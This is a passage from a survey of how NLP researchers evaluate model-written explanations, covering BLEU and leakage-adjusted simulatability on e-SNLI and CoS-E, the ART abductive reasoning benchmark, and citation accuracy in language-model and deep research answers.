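The correct explanation scores 0 because it shares only "large" and "to" with the references. The false one scores (1 × 1 × 5/6 × 2/5)^¼, or 0.76, because nearly all of its short word sequences appear in at least one reference. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, so a single unusual wording affects the score less, but the bias toward wording that resembles the references remains.

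Crowd workers also rated 100 reasons from each ComVE system, from 0 for an incomprehensible or irrelevant reason to 3 for a solid explanation. A reason that only negated or reworded the statement got 1. The table shows six of the seventeen systems:

| System | BLEU | Average human rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BUT-FIT | 22.4 | 1.84 |
| KaLM | 18.5 | 2.08 |
| panaali | 17.2 | 1.22 |
| ANA | 15.7 | 2.10 |
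| SWAGex | 7.1 | 1.75 |
| UI | 5.5 | 0.73 |
| People | – | 2.58 |

The six systems with the lowest BLEU scores also had the six lowest ratings, but among the rest, BLEU predicted the ratings poorly. ANA had the highest rating but the eighth-best BLEU score, and SWAGex was rated almost as highly as BUT-FIT with less than a third of its BLEU score. The BUT-FIT team also found that repeating the nonsensical statement word for word as its own explanation would have earned a BLEU score of 17.23, enough for fourth place.

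The results on e-SNLI were no better. When Camburu and colleagues scored one human explanation against two others for the same sentence pair, the BLEU score was 22.5. Their first model scored 22.4, although about two thirds of the explanations they checked were wrong. Another model, which wrote its explanation before predicting the label, scored 27.6, higher than the human explanations. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls automatic scoring on e-SNLI unreliable and notes that researchers usually compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand. With samples that small, a difference of a few points between two systems could easily be due to chance.

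### When the explanation gives away the answer

Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer. But an explanation can do this just by stating the answer, as in "The answer is meow because meow is right," which gives no reason for the answer. Hase and colleagues call this label leakage.

Leakage is hard to avoid, since a good explanation usually mentions its conclusion. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. They therefore don't count leakage as a fault, but they adjust for it with a score called leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS. A second model, the simulator, tries to predict the first model's answer from three different inputs. For each example *i*:

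- *aᵢ* is 1 if the simulator is right when it sees the question and the explanation, and 0 otherwise.
- *bᵢ* is 1 if it is right when it sees only the question, and 0 otherwise.
- *kᵢ* is 1 if it is right when it sees only the explanation, which counts as leaking, and 0 otherwise.

LAS₁ is the average of *aᵢ* − *bᵢ* over the leaking examples, and LAS₀ is the same average over the others. Then

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

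Suppose a model explains ten answers and eight of the explanations leak:

| Explanations | Number | Simulator right from the question | Right with the explanation added | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaking | 8 | 5 | 8 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Not leaking | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 = −0.5 |

The explanations raise the simulator's success from 6 out of 10 to 8 out of 10, but LAS is (0.375 − 0.5) / 2, or about −0.06, because the explanations that don't leak are misleading. The example also shows a weakness of the score, since two of the ten explanations determine half of it. On e-SNLI, only about 3% of human explanations don't leak, yet they determine half of the human score.

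Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four systems based on T5. The scores are multiplied by 100:

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI LAS | e-SNLI BLEU | CoS-E LAS | CoS-E BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 4.31 | – | 14.73 | – |
| Explains every option, then chooses | 6.74 | 20.94 | 10.32 | 7.14 |
| Explains once, then answers | 0.55 | 19.96 | 3.76 | 7.12 |
| Answers, then explains that answer | 4.34 | 19.41 | −1.31 | 5.43 |
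| Answers and explains separately | −15.83 | 19.54 | −7.07 | 6.33 |

The system that explained every option scored close to people on both datasets, given the margins of error of about 2 to 5 points. BLEU shows almost none of these differences. On e-SNLI, the last two systems are 20 points apart on LAS but have almost the same BLEU score.

Crowd workers' ratings did not follow LAS either. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, perhaps because people prefer explanations that state their conclusion. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that an explanation adds anything. To check the simulator, three of the researchers did its task on 600 examples. Their leakage judgements agreed fairly well with the simulator's (correlation 0.53), but their LAS scores for individual examples agreed less (0.29).

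A high LAS does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. The system that answered e-SNLI questions before explaining its answers matched people on LAS, but its explanations could have been justifications for answers it had reached in some other way.

### Explanations that contradict each other

If a model's explanations reflect stable beliefs, they shouldn't contradict one another. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions in the e-SNLI model that explains before it chooses a label:

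1. Train a second model to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis.
2. Take one of the original model's explanations and turn it into statements that conflict with it, by deleting "not" or changing the template. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Have the second model write a hypothesis that might lead to the conflicting statement.
4. Give the original model this hypothesis with the old premise, and check whether its explanation is one of the conflicting statements.

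One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the model chose entailment and explained that "Snowboarding is done outside". For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it chose contradiction and explained that "Snowboarding is not done outside".

The search produced 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test pairs. Judging by a sample, 82% of them came from realistic hypotheses, which leaves about 443, or one for every 22 test pairs. This probably underestimates how often the model can contradict itself, because the search counted only exact matches with its list of conflicting statements. But the researchers found no contradictions when they looked through the model's explanations by hand, so contradictions may be rare in ordinary use.

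When a model's explanations contradict each other, either an explanation misrepresents how the model decided, or the model decided badly in at least one case. The second seems more likely for this model, because it chose each label from the explanation alone. When it labeled the snowboarder's hypothesis a contradiction, it based that label on the false statement about snowboarding. It is still unknown why the model wrote that statement.

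### Whether the answer and the explanation are connected

Making a model choose its answer from the explanation alone ensures that the answer depends on the explanation, but this method suits commonsense questions poorly. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, point out that an explanation such as "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is meant to be read with its question. On the five-option version of CoS-E, a model given human explanations was right 68.6% of the time without the questions and 80.8% of the time with them. On e-SNLI, where workers had to write self-contained explanations, the difference was only about one percentage point.

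The usual alternative is a single model that produces both the answer and the explanation. Nothing in this design ensures that the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. The training data may even make a mismatch more likely, since annotators knew the correct answer and wrote what a person would say to defend it. Training a model to imitate them does not teach it to mention shortcuts it used. Narang and colleagues conceded that their own model of this kind might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

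Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests of whether the answer and the explanation are at least connected inside a model that generates both. They applied both tests to a version of T5 and measured the quality of an explanation by how much it helped another model find the correct answer.

The first test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. Answers and explanations broke down at about the same level of noise, as they should if they come from connected processes. With moderate noise, the model still answered that people eating a hamburger with friends want to have fun, and gave a relevant reason. With slightly more, it failed to produce a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

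The second test hides the input words that most influence the answer and retrains the model. If the explanation depends on the same words, its quality should fall more than when random words are hidden. Its quality did fall more, and hiding the words that most influenced the explanation also made the answers less accurate. Both results held for e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these connections as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The first test is especially easy to pass, because enough noise in the input would probably ruin any two outputs of the same network, even unrelated ones. The second is more informative, but a plausible explanation of a question about hamburgers and friends has to draw on those words, whether or not it describes how the model chose its answer.

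### Use with newer language models

Training on these datasets did teach models to write readable explanations. Newer language models can do this without such training, so researchers now use the datasets mainly for testing. In 2026, Sun still used e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA for models that produce an answer and an explanation together. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) examines how faithful models' explanations are for e-SNLI pairs. In one example, Qwen2.5 is given the premise that two children are laughing with each other and correctly labels "children laugh" as following from it. It then takes several sentences to explain that the hypothesis is a simplified version of the premise. The explanation is fluent and correct, but it would fit almost any pair in which the hypothesis repeats part of the premise, so it reveals little about how the model reached its answer.

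Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that free-text explanations can be faithful at all. They argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers worse. They consider the existing tests of faithfulness unsuitable for free-text explanations, so in their view a good result on one of them would not show that an explanation is faithful.

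*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) reviews which datasets could show whether explanations help people make decisions with an AI system, and finds no realistic application for ECQA or Sen-Making. In Sen-Making, people can already tell which of two statements is nonsense 99.1% of the time, so they don't need a model's answer or an explanation of it.

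## Choosing or writing the most plausible explanation of events, 2019 to 2026

Abduction is inference to the most plausible explanation of what was observed, so the explanation is itself the answer rather than a justification for one, as it is in e-SNLI and CoS-E. Someone who comes home to a ransacked house and suspects a burglar is reasoning abductively. No text states the cause, so there is no gold evidence to select, and even careful reasoning can lead to a wrong conclusion.

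*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced ART, the first large dataset for abductive reasoning about everyday stories. Each example gives an earlier observation and a later one, and the system has to work out what happened between them. In one example, Jenny cleans her house and goes to work, leaving a window slightly open. When she gets back, the house is a mess. One hypothesis is that a thief came in through the window, and another is that Jenny opened a window at work and the wind scattered her papers. The second is plausible on its own but doesn't explain the mess at home.

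### The choice task and the writing task

In ART's choice task, the system sees two hypotheses and should pick the one that is more probable given both observations. If the observations are *O*₁ and *O*₂ and a hypothesis is *h*, Bayes' rule makes this probability proportional to

P(*h* | *O*₁) × P(*O*₂ | *h*, *O*₁).

The first factor is how likely the hypothesis is after the earlier observation. The second is how likely the later observation is if the hypothesis and the earlier observation are both true. A simpler model could drop *O*₁ from the second factor and check the hypothesis against each observation separately. Bhagavatula and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the story of Carl, who goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. Here are both calculations, with made-up probabilities:

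| | The cashier was rude | The store had only corn tortillas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the hypothesis, given Carl's errand | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of frustration, for any shopper | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability of frustration, given Carl's errand | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Score with the observations checked separately | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 |
| Score with the observations combined | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 |

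A rude cashier would annoy almost anyone, while few shoppers care which tortillas are in stock. Only the combined calculation picks the right explanation.

In the writing task, the system sees only the observations and has to produce a hypothesis. A language model writes it word by word, and the probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on:

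P(*h* | *O*₁, *O*₂) = Πᵢ P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁, *O*₁, *O*₂).

Training raises this product for human-written hypotheses, so the model learns to imitate human explanations without having to compare them.

### Adversarial filtering

ART's observations are the beginnings and endings of five-sentence stories from an existing collection. Crowd workers wrote a short sentence about what happened in between, and other workers changed a few words to make the story unlikely. This produced more than 200,000 hypotheses for over 20,000 pairs of observations. Because the edits are small, the right and wrong hypotheses are similar in style and vocabulary.

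BERT could still choose correctly 88% of the time. To remove pairs that a model could tell apart by patterns in the wording, Bhagavatula and colleagues used adversarial filtering, which selects options that a particular model finds hard:

1. Train BERT on a random part of the data and have it answer the remaining questions.
2. Where BERT is right, look among the other hypotheses for the same story for a pair on which it favors the plausible one less strongly, and swap that pair in.
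3. Repeat this for 50 rounds with a new random split each time. Early rounds replace nearly all the pairs that BERT gets right, and the last rounds only about a fifth of them.

A story with four plausible and nine implausible hypotheses, about average for ART's training data, has 36 possible pairs. The development and test sets include only the one pair per story that the filter selected.

Filtering lowered BERT's accuracy by about 20 points, and it also lowered the accuracy of another model, GPT, from 80% to 63.1%. But BERT may fail on a pair because the inference is subtle or because the supposedly implausible hypothesis is about as good as the other one, and the filter does not distinguish between these cases.

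### What the models of 2019 could do

Bhagavatula and colleagues trained versions of BERT that saw only part of each question. They also made a second version of the dataset with GPT as the filtering model. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would give about 50:

| What BERT received | ART (filtered with BERT) | Version filtered with GPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypotheses only | 59.5 | 55.9 |
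| Hypotheses and earlier observation | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| Hypotheses and later observation | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| Both observations, checked separately | 68.9 | 65.3 |
| Both observations, combined | 68.6 | 72.0 |

People scored 91.4% on ART by majority vote, while the best model, BERT, scored 68.9%. A model that never saw how the story began scored only about two points lower than BERT. Most of BERT's score on ART therefore didn't require connecting the two observations, much as most of XLNet's score on HotpotQA didn't require connecting two paragraphs.

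The last two rows tie on ART partly because of the filter. The model used for filtering was the same one that combined the observations, so the filter discarded pairs that this model handled well. On the version filtered with GPT, combining the observations raised the score by almost seven points.

Crowd workers also looked at why the wrong hypothesis failed in 1,000 test questions. In 32.5% it was unlikely to follow the earlier observation, and in 45.3% it was unlikely to lead to the later one. In principle, a system could reject both kinds by checking the hypothesis against a single observation. In the other 22.2%, the wrong hypothesis made a coherent story but a less plausible one than the right hypothesis did. BERT did worst on this last group, scoring 62.5% when it combined the observations and 58.5% when it checked them separately.

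High accuracy on textual entailment did not carry over to ART either. One model labeled 88.9% of entailment pairs correctly but scored only 58.8% on ART after retraining.

Writing an explanation was even harder than choosing one. Crowd workers judged that hypotheses from the best system, a version of GPT-2 with added commonsense knowledge, explained the observations 44.6% of the time, compared with 96.0% for hypotheses written by people. In *Can Language Models perform Abductive Commonsense Reasoning?*, Kim (2022) reran these systems and collected their failures. In one story, Nikki wants candy and is later very mad at her mother. GPT-2 suggested that Nikki's mother had given her candy, which does not explain why Nikki was mad.

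### How this differs from multi-hop reasoning

An ART question comes with about 17 words of story, so there is no evidence to search for, unlike in HotpotQA. The system has to compare events that the story doesn't mention, using general knowledge of how people behave and what usually causes what.

New information can also weaken the conclusion. A thief becomes a worse explanation of Jenny's mess if she turns out to have a new puppy, whereas learning more about wrestling doesn't change Bill Watts's birth date. Abduction also reverses the task in EntailmentBank, because in abduction the system receives the facts and needs a hypothesis that would explain them.

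Like Cosmos QA, ART does not score a reason for the choice, so a system can pick the thief without explaining why the thief is more plausible than the wind.

### Alternatives to choosing between two options

Choosing an explanation is easier than finding one, because the possible explanations are already supplied. Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023), in *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?*, object that the format also treats one hypothesis as right and the other as wrong, when both or neither may be plausible. In one ART question, Ron starts work as a landscaper and immediately loses the job for insubordination. The two hypotheses are that Ron ignored his boss's orders and called him an idiot, and that the boss called Ron an idiot. The first is clearly better, but the second also works if the reader assumes that Ron answered back.

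Their alternative, L'ART, has a model judge one hypothesis at a time. The answer is yes if the earlier observation and the hypothesis together imply the later observation. Nguyen and colleagues made extra positive examples by swapping the hypothesis with the earlier observation, because "A and B" is logically the same as "B and A". They made negative examples by negating the later observation. L'ART has 498,697 examples, including others from a logic program.

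This removes the forced choice, but it also loses much of what makes the task abductive. A break-in makes a mess likely without implying it. The order of events also matters. When the two events are swapped, the thief breaks in before Jenny cleans the house, so the break-in no longer explains the mess.

Another option is to rank several hypotheses by plausibility. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, cites *L2R²* (2020) as an example. Ranking makes lucky guesses less likely. ART's training data suits it because most stories have several hypotheses of each kind, but the standard test questions have only one of each.

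A third option is to let the model reject every explanation offered. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 216 artificial problems. If everything in a bag was white, the hypothesis that some balls came from the bag explains why they are white. If instead all white things were in the bag, it follows that the white balls were in the bag, but this doesn't explain their color. The correct answer is then "Neither is a good explanation", as it was for half of the problems.

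Without worked examples, GPT-4 never gave this response when it was correct, and the best of the four models did so 12% of the time. With eight worked examples, Llama 3 70B reached 63%, while the other three stayed below 3%. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and had no room to write out their reasoning, so current models may do much better. A benchmark that always includes a good explanation would not reveal this problem.

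### When people disagree about the better hypothesis

The ART answer key records which hypothesis a worker wrote to be plausible and which one a worker wrote to be implausible. The story doesn't contain enough information to determine which is true. When other workers answered the test questions, their majority vote differed from the key on about one question in twelve.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, studied such disagreement with ChaosNLI, an earlier dataset with 100 human labels for each of about 1,500 ART questions and 3,000 entailment pairs. Language models were more accurate on examples where people agreed. The study also compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of people who chose it. Larger models came closer to the human shares, but two groups of people were much closer to each other than any model was to people.

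Even if 55 people out of 100 prefer one hypothesis and 45 prefer the other, a benchmark counts one choice as wrong. Once models score around 90% on ART, further gains may therefore come more from guessing the answer key better than from reasoning better.

### Choosing and writing in 2026

Some language models now score about as well as people on ART. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 27 datasets, including 50 questions from ART. Answering directly, Gemini-3.8-Flash chose correctly 94.0% of the time and GPT-5.6-Luna 88.0%. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 93.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. With only 50 questions, the plausible range around 94.0% is roughly 84% to 98%, so these results are compatible with scores slightly above or below the 91.4% for people. The six-point gap between the two models' direct answers amounts to three questions.

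Written reasoning helped some small models more, raising Qwen-3.5-4B from 71.3% to 87.3%. But Jev, a decision system that picks an answer without producing any text, scored 86.7%, so a system can evidently do well on ART's choice task without being able to state an explanation.

*AbductionBench* also included a format in which models could select more than one hypothesis. On ART, an average of 75.0% of responses were exactly correct in this format, compared with 84.5% when models had to pick one hypothesis.

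When models had to write the hypothesis themselves, the average score on the 50 stories was only 38.2%. The average includes some very small models, but a larger one, Qwen-3.5-27B, also fell from 92.0% to 52.7% with written reasoning. This seems to show that finding an explanation is far harder than recognizing one. *Wiring the 'Why'*, which shares several researchers with *AbductionBench*, points the other way. It tested GPT-5.4 on 500 ART choices and 300 writing examples, and the model did better at writing. The difference lies largely in what counts as correct:

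| Study | System | Choosing | Writing | A written hypothesis is correct if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bhagavatula and colleagues | Best of 2019 | 68.9% | 44.6% | people judge that it explains the observations |
| *Wiring the 'Why'* | GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 94.0% | a language model judges that it is a valid explanation |
| *AbductionBench* | Average of all systems | 84.5% | 38.2% | a language model judges that it matches one reference explanation |

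*AbductionBench* instructs its judge to give 0 to any hypothesis that names a different cause from the reference. If the reference for Jenny's story is the thief, a model's answer that a raccoon climbed in through the window gets 0, although it explains the mess well. The 38.2% is therefore better read as how often models give the same explanation as one crowd worker. The 94.0% may instead be too high, because a lenient judge may accept a hypothesis that is possible but not very likely. Neither study reports how often people agree with its judge on ART.

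BLEU rewards wording that resembles a reference, which is a problem here too. GPT-5.4 scored 3.84, only slightly more than the 3.03 of the best GPT-2 system in 2019, although the share of its hypotheses judged acceptable was about twice as high.

The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* divides abduction into generating hypotheses and selecting among them. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave abduction its logical form, had described it both ways. The survey's clearest evidence that generation is harder comes from medical diagnosis, where both tasks use the same kind of score. GPT-5.4 put a correct diagnosis among its top three for 98.7% of patients when ranking a list of candidates, but for only 63.0% when it had to name three itself. Part of the gap may come from strict matching, which counted a broader or narrower name for the right disease as wrong.

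### Unlikely outcomes and long mysteries

Everyday stories tend to have predictable explanations, which a model can produce from familiar patterns. UNcommonsense (2024) makes the task harder by pairing an ordinary situation with an unlikely outcome. In one example, Cameron invites friends to a barbecue and they end up bored, and the explanation is that there was nothing to do except eat. *Wiring the 'Why'* used a language model to compare GPT-5.4's explanations with those of crowd workers. The judging model chose GPT-5.4's in 84.0% of cases, and in 61.5% when the comparison used improved versions of the workers' explanations.

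In True Detective (2023), the solver again chooses an explanation, but the clues are spread across a long mystery story with several suspects. The average person solves 47% of the benchmark's 191 cases, and the best solvers more than 80%. GPT-5.4 solved 42.9% in *Wiring the 'Why'*. In *AbductionBench*, the best model solved 73.3% of a sample of 50. Jev, which had done well on ART's two-sentence stories, solved only 36.0%, so weighing many clues seems to require something ART does not test.

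In one case, GPT-5.6-Luna described the actual murderer as "a likely suspect" in its written reasoning but named someone else in its answer.

### Evidence that arrives in stages

To test whether models revise their answers as new evidence arrives, Salimi and colleagues adapted AthenaBench, a dataset about identifying the hacking group behind an attack. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, such as the group's motives, techniques and past operations. The model received the evidence over four to six turns and named a group after each turn.

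Eight models were each tested on 50 cases. In 78.5% of these 400 runs, the model gave the same name every time. Based on the final scores, the first name was wrong in 326 runs, and only 7 of those ended with the right one. In 2 other runs, the model switched from the right name to a wrong one. Between the first and last turns, accuracy rose from 40% to 44% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 24% to 30% for GPT-5.6-Luna, and was unchanged for the other six models. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, switched names more often, in 48% of its runs, but was never right.

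Salimi and colleagues conclude that models stick with the explanation they form from the first evidence. The results fit that conclusion, but a lack of knowledge could produce the same pattern, because a model that has learned little about a group cannot name it however much evidence it gets. Each turn also showed the model its earlier answers, which may have encouraged it to repeat them. The researchers ran each case only once, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or at its minimum.

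In other tasks, mostly medical diagnosis, the models chose what to ask or examine next. A language model given the answer judged the first step relevant in only 35% of runs. Those runs ended with a correct answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. A relevant first step may lead to better evidence, but a model is also more likely to take one when the right disease is already among its guesses.

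## Citations and step-by-step reasoning in language models' answers, 2022 to 2026

HotpotQA and WorldTree supply a fixed collection of sentences to choose from, and e-SNLI supplies reference explanations to match. A language model that writes its answer and explanation together often has no such collection or reference. It may draw on web pages that nobody has annotated or on knowledge stored in its parameters, and two good answers to the same question may share few words. Researchers therefore began to check directly whether each cited source supports the sentence that cites it, whether each step of written reasoning is correct, and whether the answer follows from the steps.

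### Long answers without gold evidence

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) contains 272,000 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One question is how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. The reference answer to each question is the one with the most votes, and these answers average 130 words. For 63% of the questions, at least one other answer also got enough votes to count as valid.

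Nobody marked the evidence either. A program found 100 web pages per question and joined the passages most similar to the question into a support document of about 860 words. In a sample of 500 questions, 65% of these documents contained the answer. Fan and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE, which, like BLEU, measures the overlap in words and word sequences with a reference answer. The support documents made almost no difference to the scores. A model that received only the question scored 22.7, and the same kind of model with the document scored 22.8.

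In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) found that their own system, which led a public ELI5 leaderboard, made little use of the Wikipedia passages it retrieved, so citing them would have made its answers look better supported than they were. When random passages replaced the retrieved ones, the system's ROUGE score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. People comparing the answers favored those based on retrieved passages by 40% to 33% in one setting and those based on random passages by 37% to 31% in another. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data, which helps explain how the system could do without the retrieved passages.

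ROUGE was also a poor measure of quality. The system's answers scored higher than the human reference answers, although people preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations without gold evidence. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including ELI5. A system searches a large collection of 100-word passages, writes an answer and cites up to three passages per sentence. An entailment model then tests whether the cited passages entail the sentence.

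Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the model judges that the passages *P* entail the sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise. For a sentence *s* that cites a set of passages *C*:

- Citation recall is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, the passage does not support the sentence alone, and the other passages support it without help.
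- Citation precision is 1 for each citation that is not irrelevant, provided the sentence has a recall of 1. Otherwise it is 0.

An answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations.

One ALCE question asks when the US broke away from England. Suppose a system's answer cites passages A and B for the claim that the US declared independence on July 2, 1776, and passage C for the claim that the Treaty of Paris was signed on September 3, 1783. Passage A gives the date of the declaration, B is a general history of decolonization, and C describes the treaty but doesn't say when it was signed.

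| Citation | Supports its sentence alone | Sentence supported without it | Recall of the sentence | Precision of the citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| B | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| C | No | No | 0 | 0 |

The answer's citation recall is (1 + 0) / 2, or 0.5, and its citation precision is 1/3, or 0.33. If C gave the date, recall would be 1 and precision 2/3.

Recall in ALCE is the share of a system's own sentences that their citations support, whereas in HotpotQA it is the share of gold sentences that the system found. So an answer can leave out most of what the reader needs and still have perfect recall in ALCE. Gao and colleagues tried returning only the first two sentences of the top search result, with that result as the citation. On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, these answers had a citation recall of 98.7 out of 100 but included only 18.9% of the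 expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore scores correctness separately.

The entailment model's judgements matched those of human annotators 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The model cannot recognize partial support. Suppose a sentence gives the dates of both the declaration and the treaty, and one cited passage has both dates while another has only the first. The second passage supports half of the sentence, but the rule counts it as irrelevant. When the automatic scoring labeled a citation irrelevant, human annotators agreed only 66.1% of the time.

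The automatic judge's errors mostly cancel out when scores are averaged over many answers, but they matter more when a system uses the same judge to select its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In a sample from ASQA, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points and the human score by only 4.6.

Citations were much weaker in answers to ELI5 questions. Without this selection, the citations of ChatGPT and GPT-4 fully supported only about half of their sentences.

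### Citation accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Companies now sell deep research systems, which search the web many times and write a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited public search and research products such as Perplexity and Copilot. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models write reports on research questions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran 1,000 prompts through the companies' APIs. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from two other benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and DRACO.

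| Source of the figure | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citation accuracy of public products | 40–80% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited claims that the source supports, leading models | 39–77% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Citation accuracy | 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search) |
| DRACO | Citation quality of the best system | 65% |
| Amani and colleagues | All claims that the citation right after them supports | 30–46% |

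These figures are not comparable. The last row is low partly because it counts every claim in an answer, including those with no citation. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, but they used different models and a different scoring procedure, and got much lower scores. The judges also vary in quality. In *DeepTRACE*, the language model's judgements of support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels.

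A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In the main test by Onweller and colleagues, nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of its citations were on topic, but the sources supported only 47.7% of its cited claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 76.8%.

When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload, since a model with more pages to combine has more chances to attach a fact to the wrong one. Their scoring may exaggerate the decline because they judge each citation separately, whereas ALCE's recall considers a sentence's citations together. A sentence that combines facts from two pages can therefore fail twice, and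 longer searches probably lead to more such sentences.

Amani and colleagues also looked for support beyond the cited pages. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the search returned. These unsupported claims were also less accurate. For ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. Citations evidently omit some of the pages that support an answer, but a claim that matches an uncited page may still come from the model's parametric knowledge rather than from that page.

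In a deep research system, a fact may pass through several language-model agents before it reaches the report. Some agents search and summarize, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final text. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each agent's output with that agent's own input in three open-source systems. They sorted the errors into four types:

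- The input does not support the statement (hallucination).
- The statement relies on input that had no citation.
- The input had citations, but the statement has none.
- The statement has citations, but they do not cover everything it relies on.

In MS-Agent, agents that summarized one document at a time made errors in only 0.9% of their sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarized all the results of a search together made errors in 62.0%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of these were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, where the orchestrator had the information but did not cite the right sources for it. Hirsch and colleagues raised citation recall by about 5 points by telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it original snippets instead of notes. The automatic labels behind these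 percentages matched human labels 76% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### Checking the written steps

Citation scores measure whether sources support the sentences in an answer, but not whether those sentences form a sound argument. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) checked whether the explanations of early large language models were factual, meaning that they agreed with the input text, and consistent, meaning that the model's answer followed from them.

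Two of their examples come from HotpotQA questions with added distractors. In one, the text states that the manga *Seito Shokun!* fills 24 volumes, and a distractor describes another work with 64. The model wrote that *Seito Shokun!* has 64 and answered "64", so its explanation was consistent with its answer but not factual. In the other, the model correctly gave George Atzerodt's birth year as 1835 and Andrew Johnson's as 1808 but named Atzerodt as the older man, so its explanation was factual but inconsistent with its answer.

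The researchers also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. They used 250 artificial two-hop questions, each about a group of people, their professions and whom they know. These are the results in percent for two models:

| Model and order | Correct answers | Factual explanations | Consistent explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, explanation first | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
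| InstructGPT, answer first | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002, explanation first | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 |
| text-davinci-002, answer first | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 |

When models wrote the answer before the explanation, nearly every explanation was consistent with the answer, but InstructGPT's explanations misreported the text about half the time. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it. When the explanation came first, it could have caused the answer, but more than a third of InstructGPT's answers did not follow from their explanations.

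False explanations still helped identify wrong answers. When InstructGPT gave its answer before its explanation, 89.6% of cases paired a right answer with a factual explanation or a wrong answer with a false one. Ye and Durrett used a program to choose the first of the model's top five answers that had a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The program could check the explanations because each had a fixed form that it could compare with the text word for word.

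### Four steps in OmanicBench

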